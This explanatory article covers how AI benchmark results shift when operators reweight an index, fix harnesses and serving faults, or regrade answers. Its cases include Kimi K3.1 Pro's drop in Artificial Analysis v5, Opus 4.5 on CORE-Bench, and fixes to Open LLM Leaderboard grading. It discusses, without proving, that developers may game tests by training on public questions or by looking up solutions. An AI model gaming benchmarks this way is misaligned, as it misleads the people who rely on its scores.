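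| Category | Test | v4.3.2 | v5 | Private questions or answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | 15% | Yes | |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 5% | Yes | |
| | GDP.pdf | 10% | 5% | No | Weight halved |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | – | 15% | Yes | Added |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 10% | No | |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | – | 15% | No | Added |
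| | CritPt | 10% | 10% | Yes | Upgraded to v2, hard subset |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | 15% | Yes | Upgraded to v1.1 |
| | Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 10% | No | Upgraded to HLE-Diamond |
| Removed | GDPval-AA | 10% | – | No | |
| | SciCode | 10% | – | No | |
| | AA-LCR | 5% | – | No | |

The two additions, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, resemble paid work more than exam questions. FrontierCode grades whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's code change. An attempt scores zero if it fails any essential check, or if a scanner flags the model for looking up the solution. Terminal-Bench-Science draws its tasks from fields such as the life sciences and mathematics.

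Tests with private questions or answers rose from 45% to 60% of the index's weight, and FrontierCode accounts for the whole increase. The other four private tests were already in the index at the same weights. The firm did make two of them harder to game, by removing the published AA-Omniscience questions and using a private list of CritPt problems. The other major addition, Terminal-Bench-Science, is public.

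Each category now has 25%, as in version 4.0. Equal weights still depend on the firm's judgment, because it decides which category each test belongs in. It moved Humanity's Last Exam from scientific reasoning to general, which made room to give Terminal-Bench-Science a 15% weight without pushing the science category above 25%. The choice of science tests changed much more than their total weight, which rose only from 30% to 35% if SciCode and Humanity's Last Exam are included.

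The upgrade to HLE-Diamond changed the format of the questions as well as their quality. The firm had previously run only text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but 272 of the 1,000 in HLE-Diamond include images. A model that can't read images gets only the text of those questions but is still scored on all 1,000, so up to 2.7 index points depend on questions it receives only in part.

### The fall of Kimi K3.1 Pro

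On 23 October, four days before version 5, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* scored it 55 and ranked it fourth. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. Moonshot had promised to publish the model's weights by 4 November, and no open-weights model had previously come so close to the best closed ones.

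Kimi scored 46 in version 5. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reported that it fell five places to ninth. Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon had entered the list in first place before the article came out, so Kimi may have lost one of those places to a new model rather than to the new tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in both versions, so its gap with Kimi widened from 3 points to 12.

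Kimi first ranked higher than most people had expected and Astra lower, and each revision moved the model closer to its expected place. But there is better evidence in Kimi's case that Artificial Analysis had already planned the change. On 4 September, seven weeks before Kimi's launch, it announced that version 5 was coming and would put more weight on held-out tests.

The 12-point figure includes Kimi as an open-weights model, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Among models whose weights were already public, Artificial Analysis scored the best at 32, 26 points behind Opus. Pearl quoted a report that the gap had been 12 points before Kimi's launch. If the 26-point and pre-launch figures use the same definition, version 5 more than doubled the gap for models with public weights, and Kimi increased its lead over them.

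Pearl suggested two explanations for the fall. One is that private questions make it harder for developers to raise scores by training on the test. The other is from the physicist Stephen Hsu, who thought American models were better at mathematics and science and said the Chinese labs he had talked to had not made this area a priority.

The published scores show where the gap came from. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives several of Artificial Analysis's scores for Kimi and Opus under the old version, and the firm's announcement of version 5 gives most of the new ones. The table multiplies each difference by the test's weight. The FrontierCode row is a minimum because the firm named DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the best open-weights model on that test, at 28%, so Kimi presumably scored no higher.

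| Test | Questions or answers | Opus's lead in v4.3.2 | Opus's lead in v5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | – | 3.75 | +3.75 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Private | – | at least 2.70 | at least +2.70 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, then HLE-Diamond | Public | 0.90 | 3.10 | +2.20 |
| CritPt, then its hard subset | Private | 0.70 | 1.60 | +0.90 |
| GDP.pdf | Public | −0.50 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
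| GDPval-AA | Public | 0.10 | – | −0.10 |
| Sum of these tests | | 1.20 | at least 10.90 | at least +9.70 |
| Published gap | | 3 | 12 | +9 |

These tests are enough to explain the whole change, though the fractions are approximate because the firm rounds the scores. About 6 of the 9.7 points come from tests with public questions, so the higher share of private tests can't directly explain those points.

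The largest contribution comes from Terminal-Bench-Science, where Moonshot had published a poor result before version 5 existed. The company's launch figures, reproduced by Franzen, were 38.1% for Kimi, 63.3% for Opus and 68.1% for Astra. Artificial Analysis later measured 34%, 59% and 63%, which are almost the same gaps. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 25% on CritPt, up from 23% for its predecessor, K3, while the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 13% to 67%. The model had become much better at software tasks but only slightly better at physics, which fits Hsu's account.

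On CritPt itself, the revision changed the two models' relative scores only slightly. Kimi went from 25% to 45% and Opus from 32% to 61%, so Kimi scored about three quarters as much as Opus on both versions. As both scores rose, the gap between them grew from 7 to 16 percentage points.

Kimi's earlier results on private tests are also evidence against gaming as the full explanation. In July, Artificial Analysis ranked K3 second on AA-Briefcase, above GPT-5.6 Sol. In September the firm more than doubled the private share of the index, and K3's score fell from 57 in July to 44 in October. Sol lost 14 points over the September revisions and Fable 5.1 lost 13, so K3 did not lose more than they did. K3.1 Pro received further training, which could in principle have targeted public tests, but it also beat Opus by 73% to 70% on the private tasks of AutomationBench-AA.

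The FrontierCode result is harder to reconcile with the science explanation, because FrontierCode tests ordinary software work. Kimi leads every other model on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 but trails Opus by at least 18 points on the private FrontierCode. We would expect this pattern if Moonshot had trained on the public tasks. It could also arise without such training, because Terminal-Bench only checks whether the program passes its tests, while FrontierCode also assesses whether a maintainer would want the code.

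The result on Humanity's Last Exam is odder. Kimi fell from 52% on the old questions to 37% on HLE-Diamond, while Opus rose from 61% to 68%. The image questions alone can't account for Kimi's fall. If it had kept its 52% on the text questions and failed every image question, it would still have scored about 38%. The published totals fit two explanations. Kimi may be weak on specialist facts, which make up half of the new set, or it may have learned some of the old answers, including wrong ones that the cleanup corrected.

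Weaker science probably explains about half of the wider gap, through Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt, and may explain part of the result on HLE-Diamond. Gaming is possible on FrontierCode and the rest of HLE-Diamond, but the published scores don't show that Moonshot trained on test questions. A possibility between these two is that the gains were real but narrower than the index suggests. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counted towards the index from September and Terminal-Bench-Science did not, so a company that wanted a high rank had a reason to work on the skills in the first test and neglect those in the second.

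Artificial Analysis could check for memorised answers more directly by comparing scores on public and private questions. AA-Omniscience has a public sample that the firm calibrated to match the private questions, and AutomationBench has both public and private tasks. If Kimi did much better on the public questions than the private ones, and other models did not, that would be good evidence that it was trained on the test. Similar scores on public and private questions would largely rule that out for those two tests, but not for Terminal-Bench.

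## Fixing the harness and the way a model is served

An operator can also raise a model's rank by rerunning it under better conditions, with the same tests and weights. The harness may have cut off correct work, or the company hosting the model may have set it up badly. Fixing such a fault is often just a correction, but some fixes also make the tasks easier or suit one developer's models more than another's.

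### How a harness can cost a model points

Even a multiple-choice test such as GPQA Diamond can be run in different ways. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared four public programs that run it and found that each used a different prompt and that default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open-weights model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so chance alone could produce a spread that wide.

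Prompts matter more when the model works as an agent. OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode with an extra message that told it to follow each project's conventions, avoid unnecessary test files and aim for "clean, mergeable code". Since FrontierCode rewards mergeable code, a model that can write it may lose points if it isn't asked to. OpenAI based the message on one in Codex and said it had not optimised it for the test. OpenAI's footnote mentions only Astra, which suggests that the other models in the table ran without the message.

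The harness also provides the tools, and a model can perform worse if it has to call them in an unfamiliar format. Epoch AI reported that switching harnesses changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Chinese company MiniMax reported a 23-point gap on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between its own programming interface and the standard one that most providers support.

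Time and token limits penalise models that work slowly, much as SciCode's 60-second cut-off penalised slow programs. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench noticed that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit on version 4.0 of the benchmark. Sonnet 5's leaderboard run used 21.6 billion tokens, against 6.5 billion for Opus 5. They thought a setting that allows 128,000 output tokens might help, but had not switched it on. A higher limit could raise Sonnet 5's score, but a user would still have to pay for all those tokens.

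Operators also differ in how they handle failed requests. In a comparison of hosting companies, Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and then marked it wrong, which lowered the scores of hosts that limit how many requests a customer can send. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allows up to 30 attempts, after which staff review the remaining failures by hand. The firm doesn't publish a result if persistent failures have distorted it. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from Datacurve, a timeout counts as a failure but a provider's error doesn't count, according to Epoch AI.

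On long tasks, the harness needs a way to handle conversations that outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes how OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 after a low result. The ARC-AGI-3 harness had discarded the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost earlier observations of a game whose rules it had to work out. For the rerun, OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between requests and replaced the discarding with compaction, which condenses older material. Sol then scored about three times as high.

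### Faults at the hosting company

Even when the harness requests high effort, the host may not apply it. This happened with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Artificial Analysis tested whether the many companies selling access to the model delivered the same quality. It ran the AIME 2025 problems at each host 32 times, with effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports median scores of 93.3% at six hosts, 83.3% at Amazon, 80% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models.

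Lucas Pickup of Microsoft Azure explained that Azure's 80% score came from using an old version of vLLM, a program for running language models. That version ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. Microsoft fixed the fault, and by 20 August Artificial Analysis had updated its chart. Azure now had 93.3%, as did another host, Groq, which had started at 86.7%. Amazon had fallen to 80%.

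Artificial Analysis had a good way to tell a fault from a weak model because the hosts were supposed to be running the same model. A host that fell 13 points behind was probably doing something differently. Microsoft then found a specific cause that should lower the score, and after the repair Azure's median matched that of the best hosts. This check isn't possible for a new closed model that only its developer runs.

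Epoch AI's comparison found more faults of this kind. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, or set lower output limits than they advertised. When requests came through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many hosts, Amazon's service did not receive the right effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Hosts also did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with the more established Qwen3. This matters for launch-day scores because operators want to test a new model when its hosts are most likely to make mistakes.

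*Token Arena* (2026) still found gaps in accuracy among 19 services running gpt-oss-120b. Software can affect scores even if the operator runs the model itself. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B scored ten points lower on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, when it ran on Ollama than on the reference software. But the models kept the same order in 19 of 20 combinations of software and benchmark, mostly because the gaps between them were large.

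Closed models have serving faults too. Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's admission that three infrastructure bugs had intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. Anyone who tested Claude in those weeks could have published a score that was too low, even if their own setup was sound.

### How computing resources affect agent scores

An agent that writes and runs programs also needs memory and processor time. Terminal-Bench 2.0 listed a recommended amount for each task, and Anthropic at first treated it as a hard limit, immediately stopping any task that exceeded it. As many as 6% of tasks in Anthropic's runs failed because of infrastructure errors, and its scores did not match those on the official leaderboard, which allowed temporary overruns.

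In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on the same tasks under six configurations, ranging from the strict limit to no limit. The table shows the three that Anthropic described in the most detail.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
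| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. The score barely changed, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Going from that level to no limit reduced errors by only 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, so the model must have solved tasks it had previously failed without crashing. With more memory, it could install large packages or run heavy test suites.

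The first increase was therefore a correction, but the second made the test easier and favoured models with certain habits. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a standard set of Python packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and finish within the limit. An operator that raises the limit after a disappointing score mainly helps the models that install the packages.

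The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Providing five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic saw the same pattern across its own models but had not rigorously tested anyone else's. It advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the operator has documented and matched the setups.

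Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method. Its maintainers ran the tasks with more resources than they needed, then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. They also gave every task eight hours, and the leading models now rarely or never run out of time. Under their new version numbering, an increase in the first number means old runs have to be repeated, an increase in the second means old answers only need regrading, and an increase in the third means the scores are still valid. Changing the resources raises the first number, because no one can work out from an old answer what a model would have done with more memory.

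The previous repair of Terminal-Bench changed scores much more than ranks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. After they fixed these in version 2.1, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the order barely changed (rank correlation 0.958). *The Silent Hyperparameter* supports the same conclusion. Most harness and serving problems seem to affect many models at once, so if a repair moves one model above its rivals, the operator should be able to explain why the fault affected that model more.

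### CORE-Bench and Claude Opus 4.5

A change of harness on CORE-Bench lifted one model far above the rest. The benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper. In the hard version, the agent gets the paper's code and has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the output. Princeton researchers include CORE-Bench in their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which they built partly to let people compare models in the same harness. They wrote a harness called CORE-Agent for CORE-Bench.

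In late November 2025 the Princeton team published a CORE-Bench score of 42% for the then-new Claude Opus 4.5, lower than the 51% for its predecessor, Opus 4.1. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the new model in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and told the team that it did much better there. The team spent three days checking and published its account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, on 3 December. Opus 4.5 scored 78% in Claude Code.

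Carlini had also found mistakes in the grading. When the team built the benchmark, it ran each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of another run. With three runs, this interval normally extends about five standard deviations either side of the average. But if all three runs gave exactly the same number, the standard deviation was zero, so an answer that differed even in the last decimal place counted as wrong. Other tasks had vague instructions, and the grader rejected answers based on reasonable readings of them.

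The team checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks by hand and marked them all correct. It dropped a ninth task, which needed a dataset that was no longer online. The score rose to 95%, with two failures left.

The percentages fit a benchmark of 45 tasks. On that count, Opus 4.5 passed 19 in CORE-Agent, 35 in Claude Code, and 42 of the remaining 44 after the hand check. So the new harness added 16 tasks and the regrading added seven. (One of the eight regraded tasks may already have counted as a pass.)

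The other Claude models that Carlini ran did not all improve:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 went from first of the four to last. Its drop was four tasks in a single run, which could easily be chance, but Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks is too large to be chance. The Princeton team was not sure what caused the gain. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered a stronger one. Running Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent with shorter instructions would be an easy way to test the second explanation.

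HAL posted a notice about the new result on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard and declared the benchmark solved. It listed Opus 4.5 first at 77.78%, with the hand-checked 95.5% in brackets, and kept the earlier entries at 42%. This is a good way to publish a revision because readers can see the old score and the separate effects of the new harness and the regrading.

However, no other score on the list has been corrected as the 95.5% was. Sonnet 4.5 still has 62% in Claude Code, although the faulty grader may have rejected some of its correct answers too. The team says such errors mostly show up with capable agents. When it built the benchmark, the best score was around 20%, and few agents got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. This explanation is plausible, but only checking the other models' failures would show how many points they had lost.

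The original 42% was an accurate record of how Opus 4.5 performed in CORE-Agent, but a poor estimate of what the model could do. The same may be true of the scores for other developers' models. Claude Code is the only model developer's tool named on the leaderboard, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-5, whose best score was 27%, would also have scored higher with OpenAI's Codex.

### One harness for all, or each model in its own

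The Princeton team had assumed that one harness would suit most models well enough. After the Opus 4.5 result, it began to consider harnesses that work well with particular models. Epoch AI points out that adjusting the harness for each model makes direct comparisons difficult and may lead the operator to tune it to the test. It recommends using a standard harness to compare models and the leading products to find out what the best models can do.

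A standard harness puts some models at a disadvantage, because developers increasingly train a model and its coding tool together. Willison quoted Meta's statement that it had "co-trained" Muse Spark 1.2 with its tool, Muse Code, so that the model would perform best there. Testing the model in another harness removes an advantage that its users would have. But testing it in Muse Code credits the model for the tool's design, which won't benefit someone who builds their own product on the model.

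Operators compromise between identical settings and settings suited to each model. Artificial Analysis says it tests all models under identical conditions, but it uses the temperature each developer recommends and gives each reasoning model the maximum output its developer allows. These adjustments are sensible, because a single output limit would cut off answers from only some models.

The coding results from early September 2026 show how much the choice can matter. The table's first column gives the DeepSWE scores that circulated at launch. The second gives the Coding Agent Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), which ran each model in its developer's own tool.

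| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 at launch | Coding Agent Index | Tool used for the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | 54 | Muse Code |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 62 | Codex |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 62 | Claude Code |

Muse Spark ranks first in one column and last in the other. The harness is only one possible reason. The index also includes Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a test of questions about code, and Meta's score came from the max effort setting, which developers could not yet use, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*.

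The first column is also weaker evidence than it looks. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) describes the launch figures as "not four observations from one controlled experiment"; the fourth is for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Companies ran their own new models and copied many of the rival scores from leaderboards or each other's announcements. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) traces Meta's number to Meta's own run in mini-swe-agent, the harness that DeepSWE's public leaderboard uses for every model. The shared harness makes the comparison fairer than most, but the leaderboard did not yet list Muse Spark on 4 September. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so even the 8-point gap between Muse Spark and Fable 5.1 is about 1.3 standard errors, assuming the two scores are independent.

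A developer's own tool doesn't always give its model the best score. Artificial Analysis measured Astra at 68% on DeepSWE in Codex, below the 74.1% that OpenAI had published and below Sol's 72% in the same tool. Scores can also differ much more between setups than between models. Marie noticed that on AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and 19.6% for Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus 5 led in both tables, but a reader who compared Sol's score from Meta with Opus 5's from Anthropic would have put Sol about 20 points ahead.

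The sharpest dispute was over Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported two results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 in the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% for $19,000 in a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributed the 99.9% to the harness.

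That headline goes too far. OpenAI's launch table put Sol at 7.8% on the same test. Even if this was Sol's score before the two settings tripled it, Sol would have reached only about 23%, so most of Astra's lead must come from the model. But OpenAI's footnote about the changed settings applies only to Astra's score. If Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, and the launch table overstated the gap between them by 37 points.

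ARC Prize published both scores on launch day instead of choosing one. Terminal-Bench similarly reports results for each combination of model and agent tool, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*. A company that wants to buy a coding tool can look at the scores for the product it would use, and one that plans to write its own harness can look at scores from a common harness. Running everything twice is expensive, but an operator that can't afford it for every model could at least offer other developers the same second run it gives to a model with a surprisingly low score.

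## Fixing the grading

Even when the harness works properly, a model can solve a task and lose the point because the grader rejects its answer. Fixing the grader is usually the easiest revision to defend, since nobody wants correct answers marked wrong. But the fix can move some models far up a ranking and barely affect others, and a more lenient grader may also accept wrong answers.

### How graders reject correct answers

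Suppose the answer key to a geometry question is √2/2, and a model ends its reply with "The side is 1/√2." A strict text match compares the characters and marks the reply wrong. A better grader extracts 1/√2, parses it and the key as mathematical expressions, and subtracts one from the other. The difference is zero, so it marks the reply right.

The better grader can still fail. It may miss the answer, for example because it looks only after a fixed phrase, or it may find the answer but not recognise it because it is written in an unusual way.

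Sometimes the answer key is wrong, as Artificial Analysis found on AA-LCR in September. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question from Humanity's Last Exam about a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The key gave the site of the damage as the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem, so a model that gave the correct answer, the midbrain, was marked wrong.

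Many operators use a language model as the grader because it can mark answers however they are worded. It can also misread an answer, or give higher marks to the style of models from its own family. To reduce this bias, Artificial Analysis uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for AA-Briefcase. The same judge always marks a given requirement, so all models are graded on it equally strictly. If each judge slightly favoured its own developer's models, the three biases might roughly cancel for those companies, but Meta and Moonshot would still be at a disadvantage.

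When the answer is a program, the grader has to run it, and correct code can fail if it exceeds the time limit, as happened on SciCode.

### When a fault changes the order

If a model really solves a share p of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share r of its correct answers, its score is p(1−r). If two models solve 60% and 50% of the tasks, and the grader rejects 20% of the correct answers from each, they score 48% and 40%. Both scores are too low and the gap is smaller, but the order is right. If the grader instead rejects 30% of the first model's correct answers and 10% of the second's, they score 42% and 45%, and the weaker model is ahead.

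A grading fault changes the ranking only if it affects some models' scores more than others. This usually happens because models write their answers differently. For example, some use decimals, and some keep explaining after giving the answer. When scores are close, a small difference is enough. If the true scores are 51% and 50%, rejecting about 2% more of the first model's correct answers produces a tie.

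An even fault still does some damage, because it shrinks the gaps between models and makes them harder to tell from noise.

### Three ways to mark one multiple-choice test

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, started the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 to rank open-weights models. Falcon-40B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, had reached the top by June. Analytics India Magazine reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had raised concerns about promoting Falcon over Meta's LLaMA. LLaMA's leaderboard score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was far below the one Meta had published.

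In Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the leaderboard team traced the difference to the software that ran and marked the test. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so an operator can mark a multiple-choice question without having the model write a full reply. The team compared three programs:

- The original program, by the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the model's answer.
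- HELM, from Stanford, gives the point only if the correct letter is what the model would actually write next.
- The EleutherAI harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each made up of a letter and the text after it.

In one of the team's examples, a model ranked the right letter above the other three but would have written "Zygote" instead. The original program counts this as correct, but HELM doesn't. Scores under the EleutherAI method also depend on how the options are worded. The method multiplies the probabilities of each option's tokens, so long options tend to score lower than short ones unless the program adjusts for length.

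| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The two programs that grade only the answer letter give similar scores, and both rank LLaMA-65B first. With the EleutherAI harness, LLaMA-65B scored almost 15 points lower than with the original program, while Falcon-40B scored only 3 points lower and took the lead. The weakest models, which had scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, scored higher with the harness. All eight models were within 19 points of each other, compared with 38 under the original program.

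The comparison doesn't show exactly why LLaMA's score dropped more. The EleutherAI prompt also left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices", so these small differences may have contributed along with the scoring.

Volunteers changed the harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face began to rerun every model. MMLU was one of four tests in the leaderboard's average, so the change raised LLaMA-65B's average by about 3 points relative to Falcon-40B's.

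The 48.8% came from a consistent method, but readers naturally compared it with published MMLU scores that came from a different one. That is a good reason to switch to the letters-only method, although the team pointed out that restricting the model to four letters may help weak models too much. The switch also did not standardize how others reported MMLU. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for still publishing scores obtained with non-standard prompts.

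### A stray full stop on DROP

Later in 2023 the leaderboard added DROP, a test in which a model reads a paragraph and has to count, sort or calculate something from it. Within three weeks the team noticed that most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on everything else. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a post-mortem on the test, describes two faults.

One grading bug was in normalisation, the step that puts answers into a standard form before comparing them. The grader turned a 10 in the answer key into 10.0, but it didn't recognise a number in the model's reply if a line break came straight after it. If a model wrote 10 and then started a new line, its answer stayed as 10 and didn't match the key.

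The harness's other fault was ending each reply at the first full stop. It cut 12.25 off at 12, and no model got a decimal answer right. When an answer had no full stop, better models often gave it, then imitated the examples in the prompt by starting another question, and continued until they reached a full stop. DROP's F1 score goes down when a reply contains words that aren't in the answer key. A correct one-word answer followed by 20 stray words scores about 9 out of 100.

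The harness applied the same rule to every model, but the rule lowered scores most for models that copied the format of the examples. Falcon-180B and Mistral-7B did much worse on DROP than expected, while Yi-34B and Tigerbot-70B did about as well on it as on the other tests.

As a quick check, the team cut the stored replies at the first line break and graded them again. The new scores agreed well with scores on the other tests. But regrading can't recover digits that the harness had cut off, and the team estimated it would need to rerun more than half of the examples. The last full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of processor time, much of it for DROP.

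The harness also followed the official DROP code closely, so a proper fix meant writing a new version of the benchmark's grading. Hugging Face removed DROP until someone wrote one. This was better than publishing the quick repair, which would still have marked decimal answers wrong.

### The Math-Verify regrading

By 2024 models had saturated several of the leaderboard's tests, and some showed signs of having trained on the questions. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives these reasons for a second version with harder tests, including MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult mathematics problems. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and the model was supposed to end its answer as they did, with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct."

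In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, a user of the site, SandInTheDunes, noted a large gap in mathematics scores between base models and versions trained to follow instructions. The leaderboard team replied that the instruction-trained models didn't keep to the format of the examples. In February 2025, the team replaced the grader with a new program, Math-Verify, and regraded all 3,751 models.

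Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists faults at every stage of the old grader, including these:

| What the model wrote | What the old grader did |
|---|---|
| "So it's 1/9" | Found no answer |
"he has 5 cars", with the 5 in a box | Found no answer |
| 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | Read it as 0 |
| 100% | Could not interpret the percent sign |
| 0.333333, where the key was 1/3 | Treated them as different |

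The box in the second row is a common way of marking a final answer in mathematical typesetting. DeepSeek's models usually wrote their answers this way, and their scores almost tripled after the fix. Scores for Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, more than doubled. Qwen's original low scores had first made the team suspicious, because they were far below the results that Qwen's developers had reported.

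The average gain was only 4.66 points, or about 61 more problems per model, but the gains were uneven enough to change the rankings. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking, with models derived from Qwen just below them. On the overall leaderboard, the first four places stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

Software that reads a model's output does need a predictable format, but that doesn't justify treating the old scores as a measure of mathematics plus the ability to follow a format. The column was supposed to show mathematical ability, and a grader that reads a correctly formatted equation as 0 doesn't measure how well a model follows the format either.

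Math-Verify tolerates rounding, so it might make the opposite error and accept an approximate number where a problem asks for an exact one, though this risk is smaller. Checking a sample of the newly accepted answers by hand would show how often that happens.

On 14 March 2025, a month after the regrading, burtenshaw wrote in a post on Hugging Face that the leaderboard was retired, and recommended several others built by the community. Hugging Face's evaluation team now lists it as archived on its *OpenEvals* page, with more than 11,000 models tested since 2023, and encourages people to build their own leaderboards.

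### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

A wrong answer key is harder to find than a bad text match, especially when few people can answer the questions. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam from questions that experts submitted. They settled on 2,500 questions in April 2025, after a bug bounty that invited the public to report errors. They removed the errors people had correctly flagged, along with questions whose answers a model could easily look up. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, scores stayed about the same.

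That July, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that develops AI for science, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions. The audit combined human review with AI analysis of published research and found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

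The way the developers built the test probably contributed to the errors in its answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a limit of about five minutes for reviewing a question, and reviewers did not have to check its accuracy in full. The developers also rejected questions that leading models answered correctly. This filter makes a test harder, but it lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

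Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and that models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes the 76 sound questions that models can answer and keeps the other 19. If it also keeps all five faulty questions, they make up 5 of the remaining 24, or 21%. These figures are invented, but they show how filtering can turn a modest error rate among submissions into a large one in the finished test.

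In response to the criticism, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Counting every answer that at least one expert disputed raised the overall rate to 25%. Much of the difference between their estimate and FutureHouse's may come from how many reviewers must object before an answer counts as disputed. The makers also started HLE-Rolling, a version of the benchmark that they keep revising.

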